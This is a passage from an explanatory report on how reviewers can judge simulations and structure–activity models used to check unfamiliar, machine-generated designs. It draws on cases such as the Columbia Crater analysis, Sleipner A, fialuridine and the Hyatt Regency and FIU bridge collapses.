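The FDA lists eight categories of evidence, including checks for software bugs and comparisons with laboratory, animal or clinical data. For each check, the manufacturer draws up a scale of rigour and picks a level that suits the model risk. The FDA recommends that manufacturers show it this plan before doing the work. Afterwards, manufacturers have to judge whether the results support the simulation and explain any goals they missed. The guidance doesn't specify how credible the simulation of a particular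 device must be, which leaves a lot to negotiation.

Applicability matters most for an unfamiliar design. V&V 40 divides it into whether engineers validated the quantity that the decision depends on and whether they did so under similar conditions. If a simulation accurately predicts how wide a stent opens, that is weak evidence that it also predicts the strain in the stent's bends. Accurate predictions for steel stents are also weak evidence that the simulation will be accurate for magnesium stents, which gradually dissolve in the body.

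The FDA guidance covers models based on physics or other first principles, but not standalone machine learning. Many design systems combine the two. Engineers train a neural network on the results of a slow physical simulation, then use the network because it is faster. The guidance applies only to the physics-based part of such a hybrid. NASA's rules also cover AI models that predict how a real system will behave. NASA asks for the origin of the training data and for validation on separate data, but acknowledges that engineers often can't inspect the model or its training set.

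The current version of the NASA standard, NASA-STD-7009B, dates from March 2024. It rates a simulation's influence on a decision from 1 to 5. The top rating, "controlling", applies when there are no data from the real system or a similar one and no other model to compare the simulation with. A simulation of a superhuman design that exists only on a computer can easily receive this rating. The standard also grades validation from 0 to 4. Level 4 requires that the simulation agree well with the real system, in its real environment, over its full range of operation.

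NASA requires engineers to determine and report these grades but sets no minimum level for any of them. Engineers must, however, either stay inside the validated range or attach a warning to the results that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this could affect the answer. NASA wrote the standard partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

### Columbia and the Crater equation

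About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers spent part of the 16-day flight estimating the damage. For the tiles that protected the underside from heat, they used a program called Crater. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives its equation:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρf^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρt^(1/6)).

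Here p is the depth of the damage, L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, and ρf is its density. V is the part of the debris's speed directed straight into the surface, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S is the tile's compressive strength and ρt is its density. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiments. Engineers adapted the equation to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985 from a 1966 formula for craters made by tiny meteoroids.

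| Quantity | Range tested or validated | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | About 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter (d) | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter (L/d) | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (ρf) | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The largest piece of foam that engineers considered during the flight measured 20 by 16 by 6 inches. Its volume was 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the largest test piece. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's best estimate was that the foam that hit the shuttle was 400 times the volume of the test piece. Nobody had tested larger pieces because nobody believed one could hit the shuttle. The engineer who ran the Crater model had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it for this strike.

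Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The team discounted this result because the equation did not account for a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, and because in tests with small debris it had always predicted deeper damage than occurred. Engineers therefore called it a "conservative" tool.

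That reputation rested on measurements of small pieces hitting single tiles, so it was not evidence about a piece hundreds of times larger. As an invented example, let s be the length of the debris relative to the largest test piece, and suppose a model predicts a depth of 2s while the true depth is s^1.5. At s = 1 the model overestimates the depth by a factor of two, and at s = 4 it is exactly right. A piece with 400 times the volume is 7.4 times as long in each direction. At that size the model predicts 14.7 and the true depth is 20, so a model that was "conservative" in every test is now about a quarter too low. Only measurements of larger pieces could have shown whether Crater also began to underestimate damage as size increased.

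The wing's leading edge was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. To assess it, the engineers used a similar formula that others had checked in 1984 against small cylinders of ice. According to the formula, debris arriving at more than 15 degrees would break through. One of the 15 possible impacts they had calculated struck the leading edge at 21 degrees. They judged that foam would not penetrate even at that angle because it is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody ran another analysis, and managers never received a full account of the assumptions. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and Columbia broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

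Later tests suggest that the engineers had been right about the tiles. The Washington Times (2003) reported that investigators fired foam at tiles at 717 to 827 feet per second and made only small craters and streaks. They then fired a 0.76-kilogram block at a leading-edge panel. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that it punched a hole about 40 centimetres across. In an earlier shot, only a corner of the block had struck, and a panel had cracked but not broken open.

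The engineers twice explained away an alarming result from outside a validated range. They were right about the tiles but wrong about the leading edge, with fatal results, and they could not have known from their data which judgment was correct. Under NASA's current rule, the Crater result would have carried a warning that the debris was three times the maximum diameter and 400 times the maximum tested volume. That warning might have strengthened the case of the engineers who were asking for photographs of the wing.

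### An error inside an accepted method

Even a familiar type of design can fail if engineers skip verification. The Sleipner A gas platform was to stand in the North Sea on a hollow concrete base of a type that Norwegian builders had already used successfully. On 23 August 1991, engineers were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger as a test. At a depth of about 65 metres, a wall cracked and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank within about 18 minutes. Nobody died, but the loss was roughly $700 million.

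The designers had used a well-known program and a standard method, dividing the concrete into elements as in the bracket example. The elements were too coarse and badly shaped where three of the hollow cells met, so the calculation underestimated the shear stress there by 47%. The real stress was about 1.9 times the calculated one. The designers made the walls too thin and the steel reinforcement too short. A more careful calculation after the accident predicted failure at 62 metres, close to the actual depth.

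Repeating the calculation with smaller elements would probably have revealed the problem, and a hand calculation might have too. At a depth of 65 metres, seawater exerts a pressure of about 650 kilonewtons per square metre on a wall. If the other side is dry and the wall spans 4 metres, each end carries half the load, or 650 × 4 / 2 = 1,300 kilonewtons for every metre of height. An engineer can do this in a minute because it is obvious which way the force goes. For a bracket made of hundreds of irregular struts, the engineer could check by hand that the forces on the whole bracket balance, but not how they divide among the struts. Reviewers of such a design have to rely on repeating the simulation with smaller elements, or on having a second team analyse the design with different software.

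### Why superhuman designs fall outside the range

Most measurements used to validate simulations come from designs that people have already built. A superhuman design will probably have to be thinner, lighter or more intricate than any of these designs to outperform them all. An optimiser also favours designs whose performance the simulation overestimates, so the predicted performance of the design it selects is more likely than that of an average design to depend on a simulation error.

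This problem gets worse as the number of adjustable values grows. Suppose that existing measurements cover 95% of the plausible settings for each value, and that a new design's values are independent. A design with 50 values then has an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of having all of them within the covered range, and a design with 200 has a chance of about 1 in 28,000. Real values are rarely independent, but a system that can adjust hundreds of them will almost certainly set at least one outside its covered range.

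The simplest way for reviewers to measure how far a design lies outside the range a simulation covers is to compare each quantity with its limits, as in the Crater table. The result depends on which quantity they choose. The foam was 3 times too large in diameter and 400 times too large in volume, but its density, speed and proportions were within the limits.

Checking one quantity at a time also misses unusual combinations. Imagine that in human-designed ventilators, wider channels nearly always have thicker walls, with a correlation of 0.9. Let x and y be a new design's channel width and wall thickness, measured in standard deviations from the average. The *Mahalanobis distance* D allows for the correlation r:

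D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²).

A core with wide channels and thick walls (x = 1.5, y = 1.5) has a distance of 1.5. A core with equally wide channels but thin walls (x = 1.5, y = −1.5) has a distance of 6.7, though neither value is unusual alone. The second core's walls might flutter in the airflow, which would not have happened in any earlier ventilator. Toxicologists use similar measures to define an applicability domain for their models of new molecules.

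Such a distance covers only the features someone chose to measure. If the list contains width and thickness but not branching, the tangled core may appear to be mid-range. The distance also doesn't convert directly into an error, because a simulation of simple bending may remain accurate far from its data, while one of condensing water may fail close to its data. The distance is most useful for deciding what to measure next. A manufacturer can build the winning design, compare it with the simulation, add the results to the data and run the optimiser again. It can also restrict the optimiser to the validated range, though this reduces performance somewhat.

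### How errors grow outside the range

Whether a model predicts accurately outside the range of its data depends largely on whether its form matches the physics. Suppose engineers apply the same torque to two wheels. The first, with an inertia of 1, accelerates at 1 unit, and the second, with an inertia of 2, at 0.5. A straight line through these points predicts an acceleration of −0.5 for an inertia of 4, so the wheel would turn backwards. If the engineers know that acceleration is proportional to 1/inertia and plot the line against that instead, they get the correct answer, 0.25.

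Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Guided Spectral Parametric Reduced-Order Modeling for Transient Prediction of Controlled Dynamical Systems*, used physical knowledge of this kind to build fast substitutes for slow simulations. They note that earlier substitutes learned from data mostly work between the cases in that data and become unreliable beyond them. Their own method predicted the behaviour of a mechanical transmission and a gas-turbine power cycle at new settings with errors below 1%. This advance weakens the case for a blanket rule against using a substitute outside the range of its data. But the researchers knew which physical relationship to build in, and experts may not know this for a design they can't explain. The researchers also tested the transmission predictions at new settings against another simulation, so the result doesn't show how well either matches a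 real machine.

A model's estimate of its own uncertainty doesn't reliably show when its answers are wrong. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) separate the uncertainty that comes from limited data, imperfect training or a poor choice of model from the uncertainty about whether the model applies to a new case. Most methods of estimating uncertainty are calibrated only for cases like those in the training data. Outside them, some methods give higher uncertainty estimates and others don't. Adding more data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. A neural network trained on a million flat-plate cores could give a very precise but completely wrong answer for the tangled core.

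### Strict validation

Engineers often adjust a simulation until it matches a measurement, which is called *calibration*. This is legitimate, but the match then proves little, because a model with three adjustable numbers can often fit three measurements exactly even if it is wrong. In a strict validation, engineers first freeze the model and decide how large an error they will accept. They then compare the model with an event that they did not use to build or adjust it.

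Few models pass such a test, even when important decisions depend on them. In *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, Cheerla (2026) examined 160 documents on simulations of how data centres respond to faults in the power grid. These responses matter because in July 2026 a single fault in the eastern United States led data centres to switch about 3,800 megawatts of demand to backup power. Cheerla found no model of a particular data centre that, with its settings fixed in advance, had successfully predicted a separate, measured event. Two studies compared a standard model with real events, and both found a mismatch. Adjusting the model to each event reduced the error, but nobody tested the adjusted model on a new event. Neither study had stated what error would be acceptable.

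One site shows why the new event matters. It dropped about a fifth of its demand when its voltage fell to 72% of normal for 67 milliseconds, but all of its demand when the voltage fell only to 75%, for 75 milliseconds. A model fitted to the first event and based only on the depth of the dip would have predicted a smaller response to the second. Cheerla also notes that operators change their protection settings, so a model may no longer match the facility. Grid operators in several countries already accept such models as proof that a data centre meets their rules. During consultation on Australia's rule, one submission argued that validating these models as strictly as models of generators "may be infeasible".

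A ventilator simulation is much easier to check, because a laboratory can create the event it predicts. The manufacturer would give reviewers a locked copy of the simulation and a prediction of how much water the core will hold after a humid night, and everyone would agree on an acceptable error of, say, 20 grams. An independent laboratory would then weigh a real core. If the simulation predicted 30 grams and the core held 240, reviewers would know not to rely on it to predict water content. If it passed in three different climates, they could reasonably trust it for the climates in between, which would save many more tests than the checking requires.

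### Effects that the simulation does not represent

NASA's scales measure how well a simulation can be used to answer a particular question. A simulation of the tangled core could predict the behaviour of air, heat and perhaps water very well, and reach level 4 on every scale, without modelling mould at all. If the question was how much heat the core recovers, a perfect score is no evidence about what the occupants will breathe.

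Simulating patients along with the device helps to some extent. The FDA describes an emerging method that combines a model of a device with models of many different patients. Such a virtual trial might show that a stent strains narrow arteries too much. It would not reveal an allergy to the metal unless the models included the immune system, and most of the body's responses are much harder to write as equations than the strain in a stent.

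NASA advises engineers that what a model omits can be as important as what it includes. Reviewers can therefore take the list of everything that crosses the product's boundary and mark each item that the simulation calculates. For the ventilator, they might mark air, heat and water, but not sound, spores or fumes from new plastic. Each unmarked item needs a test or an expert's judgement, however accurately the simulation calculates the others.

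## Predicting the toxicity of new molecules

Most of the body's reactions to a substance are too complicated to simulate from physical laws, so toxicologists often predict them by comparing the substance with others already tested. Suppose the ventilator's manufacturer wants to coat the tangled core and asks a human-blind design system for a cheap molecule that repels water and sticks to plastic. The system proposes one that no chemist has made. Traces of the coating will reach the bedroom air, so reviewers need to know whether it is poisonous.

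### How a structure–activity model works

A *structure–activity model* predicts a molecule's effects from numbers that describe its structure, called *descriptors*. These include its weight, its number of rings and how readily it dissolves in fat. Modellers collect compounds whose effects have been measured, calculate their descriptors, and fit a formula or a machine-learning system that predicts the effects from the descriptors. The model can then assess a new molecule in a fraction of a second, before anyone makes it.

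Tiwari, Mądra-Gackowska and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data*, used 40 descriptors to predict how much of a compound passes from the blood into the brain in rats and mice. They trained 300 small decision trees on 740 compounds, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The most important descriptor was the polar surface area, roughly the part of a molecule's surface that attracts water. Compounds with a large polar area mostly stay out of the brain. Other models look for *structural alerts*, fragments that chemists associate with a particular harm, such as damage to DNA.

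Both kinds of model rely on similar molecules having similar effects. They often do, but a small change to a molecule can greatly change its toxicity. Replacing one hydrogen atom in acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, with fluorine gives fluoroacetic acid, whose sodium salt is a rat poison. A model is unlikely to predict such a large change unless its training data contain a comparable case.

A novel molecule is the hardest case because it may have no close relatives in the data. With structural alerts, the resulting error can make a toxic molecule look safe. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) points out that a prediction of "no effect" may only mean that the model was never trained on the relevant fragment.

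Suppose a design system proposes 10,000 molecules, of which 1,000 are toxic, and a model classifies 90% of each group correctly. It clears 8,100 harmless molecules and 100 toxic ones, so 1.2% of the cleared molecules are toxic. If the molecules are so unusual that the model does no better than chance, 10% of the cleared molecules will be toxic, the same share as before screening. The share could rise further if the manufacturer set the design system to minimise predicted toxicity, because the system would then favour molecules whose toxicity the model underestimates.

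### The OECD's principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, coordinates its members' rules for testing chemicals. In 2004 it agreed on five principles for judging a structure–activity model:

| Principle | What a reviewer should be able to find |
|---|---|
| A defined endpoint | The exact property that the model predicts, and how laboratories measured it |
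| An unambiguous algorithm | Enough detail for someone else to reproduce a prediction |
| A defined domain of applicability | The kinds of molecule for which the model is reliable |
| Appropriate measures of fit, robustness and predictive power | Results on compounds that played no part in building the model |
| A mechanistic interpretation, if possible | A reason why these descriptors should affect this property |

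Only the last principle includes the words "if possible", so a regulator can accept a model that nobody can explain. But experience showed that even a valid model can give unacceptable predictions, so in 2023 the OECD added four principles for individual predictions.

First, the input must be correct. For the coating, it must describe the molecule that people will actually breathe, along with any impurities and breakdown products. Second, the substance must lie within the model's applicability domain. Third, the prediction must be reliable, which reviewers can check by seeing how well the model predicts similar, tested substances. Fourth, the outcome must be fit for the regulatory purpose. If a rule depends on whether a substance's solubility is above 0.10 milligrams per litre, a very uncertain prediction of 0.09 is not enough to decide.

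### Two ways to draw the domain

The *applicability domain* is the range of chemical structures for which toxicologists consider a model's predictions reliable. It serves the same purpose as the validated range of a physical simulation, but it is harder to define because molecules differ in so many ways.

One common method uses *leverage*, which measures how far a molecule's descriptors are from those of a typical training compound. If x is the list of the molecule's descriptors and X is the table of descriptors for all the training compounds, the leverage is

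h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

Modellers usually place a molecule outside the domain if h is greater than 3(p + 1)/n, where p is the number of descriptors and n is the number of training compounds. For the brain model, the threshold is

3 × (40 + 1) / 740 = 0.166.

The average leverage of the training compounds is about (p + 1)/n, so the rule excludes molecules with more than three times the average. Leverage h is related to the Mahalanobis distance D by h ≈ (1 + D²)/n. The threshold leverage of 0.166 therefore corresponds to a distance of about 11, compared with about 6 for a typical compound with 40 descriptors. One compound that Tiwari and colleagues tested had a leverage of about 19, more than a hundred times the threshold.

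The other method compares a molecule with its nearest neighbours in the training data. Software lists the kinds of small fragment in each molecule, then calculates the *Tanimoto similarity* of two molecules by dividing the number of kinds they share by the number that occur in either. If one molecule has 30 kinds of fragment, another has 40 and they share 20, their similarity is 20 / (30 + 40 − 20) = 0.4.

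In *ERβ-Score*, Khan, Zahid and colleagues (2026) averaged a molecule's similarity to its five nearest neighbours and put it outside the domain if the average was below 0.242. They chose this figure because 5% of their training compounds scored lower. *An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* uses only the nearest neighbour and requires a similarity of at least 0.413. A molecule whose five nearest neighbours all had a similarity of 0.3 would be inside the domain under the first rule but outside it under the second.

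The choice of descriptors also affects which molecules fall inside the domain. *Establishment of an Integrated Model for Predicting Compound Mutagenicity* reports that 127 compounds fell outside the domain with one set of descriptors and only 8 with another. A manufacturer could therefore bring an outlying molecule inside the domain by choosing a different definition, so reviewers should ask for the definition before they see the prediction.

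### How much worse predictions get outside

Several recent papers report accuracy on both sides of the boundary, most of them using one of two measures. *ROC-AUC* is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen active compound a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *R²* is the share of the variation in the measurements that a model accounts for, so a model that always predicts the average scores 0.

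| Property predicted | Measure | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity at oestrogen receptor β, a protein that responds to a sex hormone | ROC-AUC | 0.87 (316 compounds) | 0.41 (23 compounds) |
| Passage from blood to brain in rodents | R² | 0.64 (199 compounds) | 0.16 (13 compounds) |
| Inhibition of thrombin, an enzyme that makes blood clot | R² | 0.60 (962 compounds) | −0.004 (76 compounds) |
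| Activity as an odorant | Share of wrong predictions | 9.2% (380 compounds) | 15.0% (40 compounds) |

The first three models do little or no better than guessing outside their domains. The odorant model, from *Odor-Sight*, loses much less accuracy there. None of the four predicts injury directly, but a substance that unexpectedly inhibited thrombin could cause bleeding, and one that entered the brain could affect it.

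The oestrogen receptor result comes from only 23 compounds, so its margin of error is roughly 0.25 in either direction. It is therefore good evidence that the model does worse outside its domain, but not that it does worse than guessing. Khan and colleagues also define an active compound in two ways in different parts of the paper, which is the kind of ambiguity the OECD's first principle is meant to prevent.

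The brain result has a more serious problem. Nine of the 13 outside compounds had unusual structures. The other four had ordinary structures, but Tiwari and colleagues classed them as outside because the model's errors on them were more than three times the typical error. Nobody can apply that rule to a new molecule, because calculating the error requires the measurement that the model was supposed to replace.

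A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The typical error over all the test compounds was 0.47 on the model's logarithmic scale, so each of the four errors was presumably larger than 1.42. Together they contribute at least 4 × 1.42² = 8.1 to the outside group's sum of squared errors, which is 13 × 0.96² = 12.0. That leaves at most 3.9 for the other nine, a typical error of √(3.9/9) = 0.66, compared with 0.44 inside the domain. These errors correspond to a factor of up to 4.6 for compounds with unusual structures and 2.7 for those inside the domain. The domain is still useful, but less so than the fall in R² suggests, and four of the largest errors were on molecules that a reviewer would have had no reason to question.

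### Why being inside is not enough

Accuracy can also vary within the domain. In the thrombin study, R² was 0.75 for the quarter of test compounds most similar to the training data and 0.26 for the least similar quarter. A reviewer who knows only that a molecule is inside the domain cannot tell how accurate its prediction is likely to be.

Khan and colleagues tested their receptor model on data from a separate American testing programme, which had used living cells instead of the binding tests behind their training data. At its normal cut-off, the model found only 9.9% of the active compounds, so reviewers using such a model to screen for hormone disruption would miss about nine in ten. The applicability domain did not reliably flag the failures. The model's ROC-AUC was still 0.71, so a lower cut-off would catch more active compounds but also raise more false alarms.

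Errors can be largest for the substances that matter most. In *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption*, Hou, Ji and colleagues (2026) predicted how strongly chemicals bind to a protein that carries thyroid hormone in the blood. The average error was about 15 percentage points for weak binders and 26 for strong ones, probably because the training data contained few strong binders. At least 96% of the test compounds were inside the model's applicability domain, but Hou and colleagues caution that this is mainly because all their compounds came from the same collection.

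The coating molecule may well resemble PFAS, a family of long-lasting fluorine compounds that manufacturers use to repel water. *A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction* describes a model whose accuracy stayed about the same across the range of similarity to the training data that the researchers tested. But they had only 209 compounds, and most of the 20,793 untested PFAS were less similar to the training data than any compound they evaluated, so the steady accuracy is not evidence of how well the model would do on those.

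Many models come without a stated domain. Evangelista and Papa (2025) reviewed 86 quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models for predicting thyroid hormone disruption, published between 2010 and 2024. They found no explicit domain for 32 of them, or about 37%, although researchers had tested all but three on separate compounds. Some of the 32 covered a single chemical family, which sets an implicit limit. The models covered 11 of the more than 20 known ways in which a chemical can begin to disrupt the thyroid system. The others had no model, a gap that no model's stated domain would show.

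### What a reviewer does when a molecule falls outside

The OECD advises regulators to set aside a prediction that is clearly outside the domain, unless there is a good reason to keep it, such as new data on similar substances. If the coating's manufacturer made ten closely related molecules, measured their toxicity and found that the model had predicted it well, reviewers could place more trust in the model's prediction for the coating.

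Consulting more models is cheaper but less convincing. Van Dijk, Agalliadou and colleagues, in *A framework for chemical hazard assessments under "Safe and Sustainable by Design"* (2026), either drop predictions that fall outside a model's domain or pass them to experts. They warn that agreement between models does not guarantee reliability. Models that share training data can easily make the same mistakes. The verdict also depends on how reviewers combine the predictions. If two models predict that a substance is harmless and a third predicts that it causes cancer, a majority vote clears it, but a cautious rule that heeds any prediction of harm does not.

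When predictions can't settle whether a molecule is toxic, someone has to make it and test it. Laboratories usually start with cells. They can expose bacteria to the substance and count mutations, or check whether it kills human liver cells. These tests are quick, but a dish of liver cells has no immune system, and a three-day test cannot reveal harm that takes three months to appear. Animal tests involve a whole body and can run for months. For medicines, researchers commonly use one rodent and one non-rodent species, in case the two react differently.

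Researchers next test a medicine in volunteers at gradually increasing doses. To set the first dose, they often take the highest dose that did not harm the animals, convert it to a human equivalent and divide by at least ten. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the human equivalent is about 8, so the first volunteers would receive no more than 0.8. Manufacturers don't ask volunteers to inhale a ventilator coating, so the first people exposed to it, apart from factory workers, may be customers.

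### Fialuridine

In 1993, fialuridine, a drug that had been through these steps, killed five people. It was a treatment for chronic hepatitis B that resembled one of the building blocks of DNA and stopped the virus from copying itself. Tests in mice, rats, dogs and primates had not indicated that it would damage the human liver, according to *Evidence-based selection of training compounds for use in the mechanism-based integrated prediction* of liver injury. BioWorld reported that 67 people had taken part in earlier trials, none taking the drug for more than four weeks.

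*Hepatic failure and lactic acidosis due to fialuridine (fiau)* (Mckenzie, Fried and colleagues, 1995) describes a trial in which 15 patients began a 24-week course of fialuridine. They took small doses, 0.10 or 0.25 milligrams per kilogram a day, and doctors examined them every week or two. For eight weeks the side effects were mild and the virus almost disappeared. In the 13th week one patient's liver suddenly failed. The researchers stopped the trial immediately, but the damage continued after patients had stopped taking the drug. Seven patients developed severe liver toxicity, of whom five died and two survived after liver transplants.

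Fialuridine probably damaged *mitochondria*, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The drug became part of their DNA, so the harm built up slowly. Peltz and Glenn's *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* cites evidence that human mitochondria have a transporter protein that lets the drug in and that mouse mitochondria lack it, which may be why the mice were unharmed. Starting with a small dose gave little protection because patients took the drug every day and the harm depended on the total dose.

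With no liver failure among 67 people, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate at 4.5%. That bound applied only to courses of up to four weeks. In the longer trial, 7 of 15 people (47%) had severe liver toxicity.

The earlier trials had also gone less well than they seemed to. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) concluded in hindsight that the drug had already killed one patient, who died four months after finishing a 28-day course. Another patient noticed numbness and tingling five months after his last dose. The researchers had also seen liver enzymes rise in the blood, which is normally a warning sign. In hepatitis B, the same rise often means that the body is clearing the virus, so they took it as evidence that the treatment was working. The trials had no untreated group to show which explanation was right.

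The Institute of Medicine judged that the researchers had acted appropriately given what they knew. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, argued that both the animal tests and the early trials had shown toxicity, and that researchers had misread it. Either way, more of the same short tests would not have helped much. A longer animal study might not have helped either, if the animals lacked the transporter.

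### Replacing animal tests

The fialuridine case strongly supports using human tissue in tests. Peltz and Glenn describe mice with livers made largely of human cells, in which the drug does cause liver failure. However, researchers developed this test knowing what fialuridine does, so it is harder to say how well such tests would detect a harm nobody has seen before.

American rules no longer imply that safety evidence must come from animals before a drug's first human trial. In September 2026, the FDA replaced the term "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests", which include human cells, computer models and *organs-on-chips*, small devices that keep living cells in conditions like those in the body (FDA, 2026). The rule does not ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence. The FDA also published 25 example uses of the newer methods. Progress elsewhere is uneven,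 and RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* lists agreement between countries among the remaining challenges. A company that sells in several markets may therefore still need animal tests in some of them.

Cost is one reason for the change. According to Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), a typical programme for an antibody drug uses 144 primates at up to $50,000 each, or as much as $7.2 million. A liver chip tested on 27 drugs detected 87% of the toxic ones and raised no false alarms, but in October 2026 it was still waiting for the FDA to qualify it. These results are good, but the sample is small. Even if all 27 drugs had been harmless and none had raised a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 11% by the rule of three. Another test would also have to catch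 the 13% of toxic drugs that the chip missed.

The FDA's rule covers medicines, so it does not apply to the ventilator's coating. In Europe, van Dijk and colleagues recommend using structure–activity models to screen new chemicals early, while a company can still switch molecules cheaply. They say that the predictions cannot replace experiments or expert judgement.

### Trials of AI-designed drugs

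AI-designed drugs have an encouraging early safety record. Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in Phase I, the first stage of human trials, which mainly tests for harm. This is well above the usual industry rate. But the developers had chosen these molecules using extensive data on human biology and had put them through the usual laboratory and animal tests, so their success shows little about molecules from a human-blind system.

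The trials were also mostly short. Rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease, is one of the most advanced drugs for which AI systems proposed both the biological target and the molecule. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Serious side effects from treatment were uncommon and about as frequent in every group, although some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. A trial this short can miss delayed injuries, and a 12-week trial of fialuridine would have ended just before the first patient's liver failed. Even if none of the 54 patients on rentosertib had suffered a particular injury, the injury's true rate could have been as high as 5.6%. Regulators rely partly on surveillance after approval to find injuries that are rarer or slower to appear.

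## How design review failed in structural collapses

The methods described so far can find a hazard only if somebody applies them and acts on the result. Three well-known American structures collapsed because nobody did, although short calculations could have revealed the fatal errors. These collapses show what review can miss even when reviewers can understand the design, but not how often this happens, because designs corrected in time rarely make the news.

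### One rod or two

On 17 July 1981, two walkways across the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell on a crowd at a dance. The hotel had been open for about a year. In *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues at the National Bureau of Standards, a US government laboratory, counted 113 dead and 186 injured. Later counts, including the one in the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), give 114 dead.

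The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the approved drawings, six long steel rods ran from the roof through the beams of the upper walkway to the beams of the lower one, with a nut under each beam to hold it up. During construction, the steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. One ran from the roof to the upper walkway, and the other hung from the upper walkway and held the lower one.

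Simple statics is enough to work out the effect. Let P be the load that each walkway puts on one hanging point. With a continuous rod, the nut under the upper beam holds up only the upper walkway:

force on the upper nut = P.

The lower walkway's load travels up the rod, through a hole in the upper beam, without pressing on that beam. With two rods, the lower rod pulls the upper beam down with a force P, and the nut has to hold up both walkways:

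force on the upper nut = P + P = 2P.

The rod above the upper walkway carries 2P in both versions, so an engineer who checked only the rods would have found no difference. Similarly, two people hanging from a rope put the same load on it whether the lower person holds the rope or the upper person's ankles, but in the second case the upper person's grip must support them both.

Marshall and colleagues tested copies of the connection and parts of the wreckage. They concluded that even the original detail would have had only about 60% of the strength expected under the city's building code. The change doubled the strength the connection needed without making it stronger, so the changed connection had only about 30% of the expected strength. The load on it that evening was 31% of the expected strength.

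The original design would have violated the building code, but it would not have collapsed during the dance. As built, the walkways could barely support their own weight. Marshall and colleagues estimated from a television crew's video that 63 people were on the two walkways. At 160 pounds each, they would have added about 10,000 pounds to a structure that weighed 142,000 pounds, an increase of 7%.

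The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the fabricator's drawings of the two-rod version, but nobody seems to have calculated the strength of the connection. Bernhardt (2016) reports in *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* that structural engineers in Kansas City customarily left most ordinary steel connections to the fabricator. The Hyatt's fabricator sent its unfinished drawings to an outside firm without asking it to check the connection. The firm saw the connection on the drawings and assumed someone had already designed it. The two people who best knew the background of the design had left the structural firm early on.

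The structural firm's project manager accepted the change on the condition that the fabricator submit it formally, but the fabricator never did. When a technician at the firm asked about the rods' strength, the project manager answered from memory. The question came up again when the firm rechecked its design after part of the lobby roof failed during construction, but nobody pursued it. According to Structure magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, the firm's policy required more than a technician's check of sizes and materials for connections that had no backup. Neither the project manager nor the *engineer of record*, who takes professional responsibility for a design, reviewed the drawings.

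A grand jury found no evidence of illegal action by the designers. Missouri's licensing board charged the two engineers with gross negligence and misconduct, and after a 27-day hearing a judge found against them. Both lost their licences. Victims and their families received more than $100 million in damages.

### A reviewer without the budget

Everyone involved in the pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami knew that it needed an outside check. A single row of sloping concrete members joined its deck to a concrete canopy, and investigators later found no other bridge like it. On 15 March 2018, before the bridge was finished, its main span fell onto a road where cars were waiting at a red light, killing six people. In *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed calculation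 errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, and an inadequate review by another firm, Louis Berger.

The span failed at its northern end, where the last sloping member met the deck. This member pushed outwards as well as down, and the joint had to stop it from sliding off the end of the bridge. FIGG designed the joint for a sliding force of just under 1,000 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration each modelled the span with different software and calculated sliding forces of 1,806 to 1,846 kips.

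A hand calculation could have raised the alarm. The span weighed about 930 tons, according to OSHA's *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University* (2019), from the federal workplace safety agency. That is 1,860 kips, so each end carried 930. Because of its slope, the last member pushed outwards about 1.6 times as hard as it pushed down. The design code multiplies a structure's own weight by 1.25 for safety, which gives

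930 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 1,860 kips.

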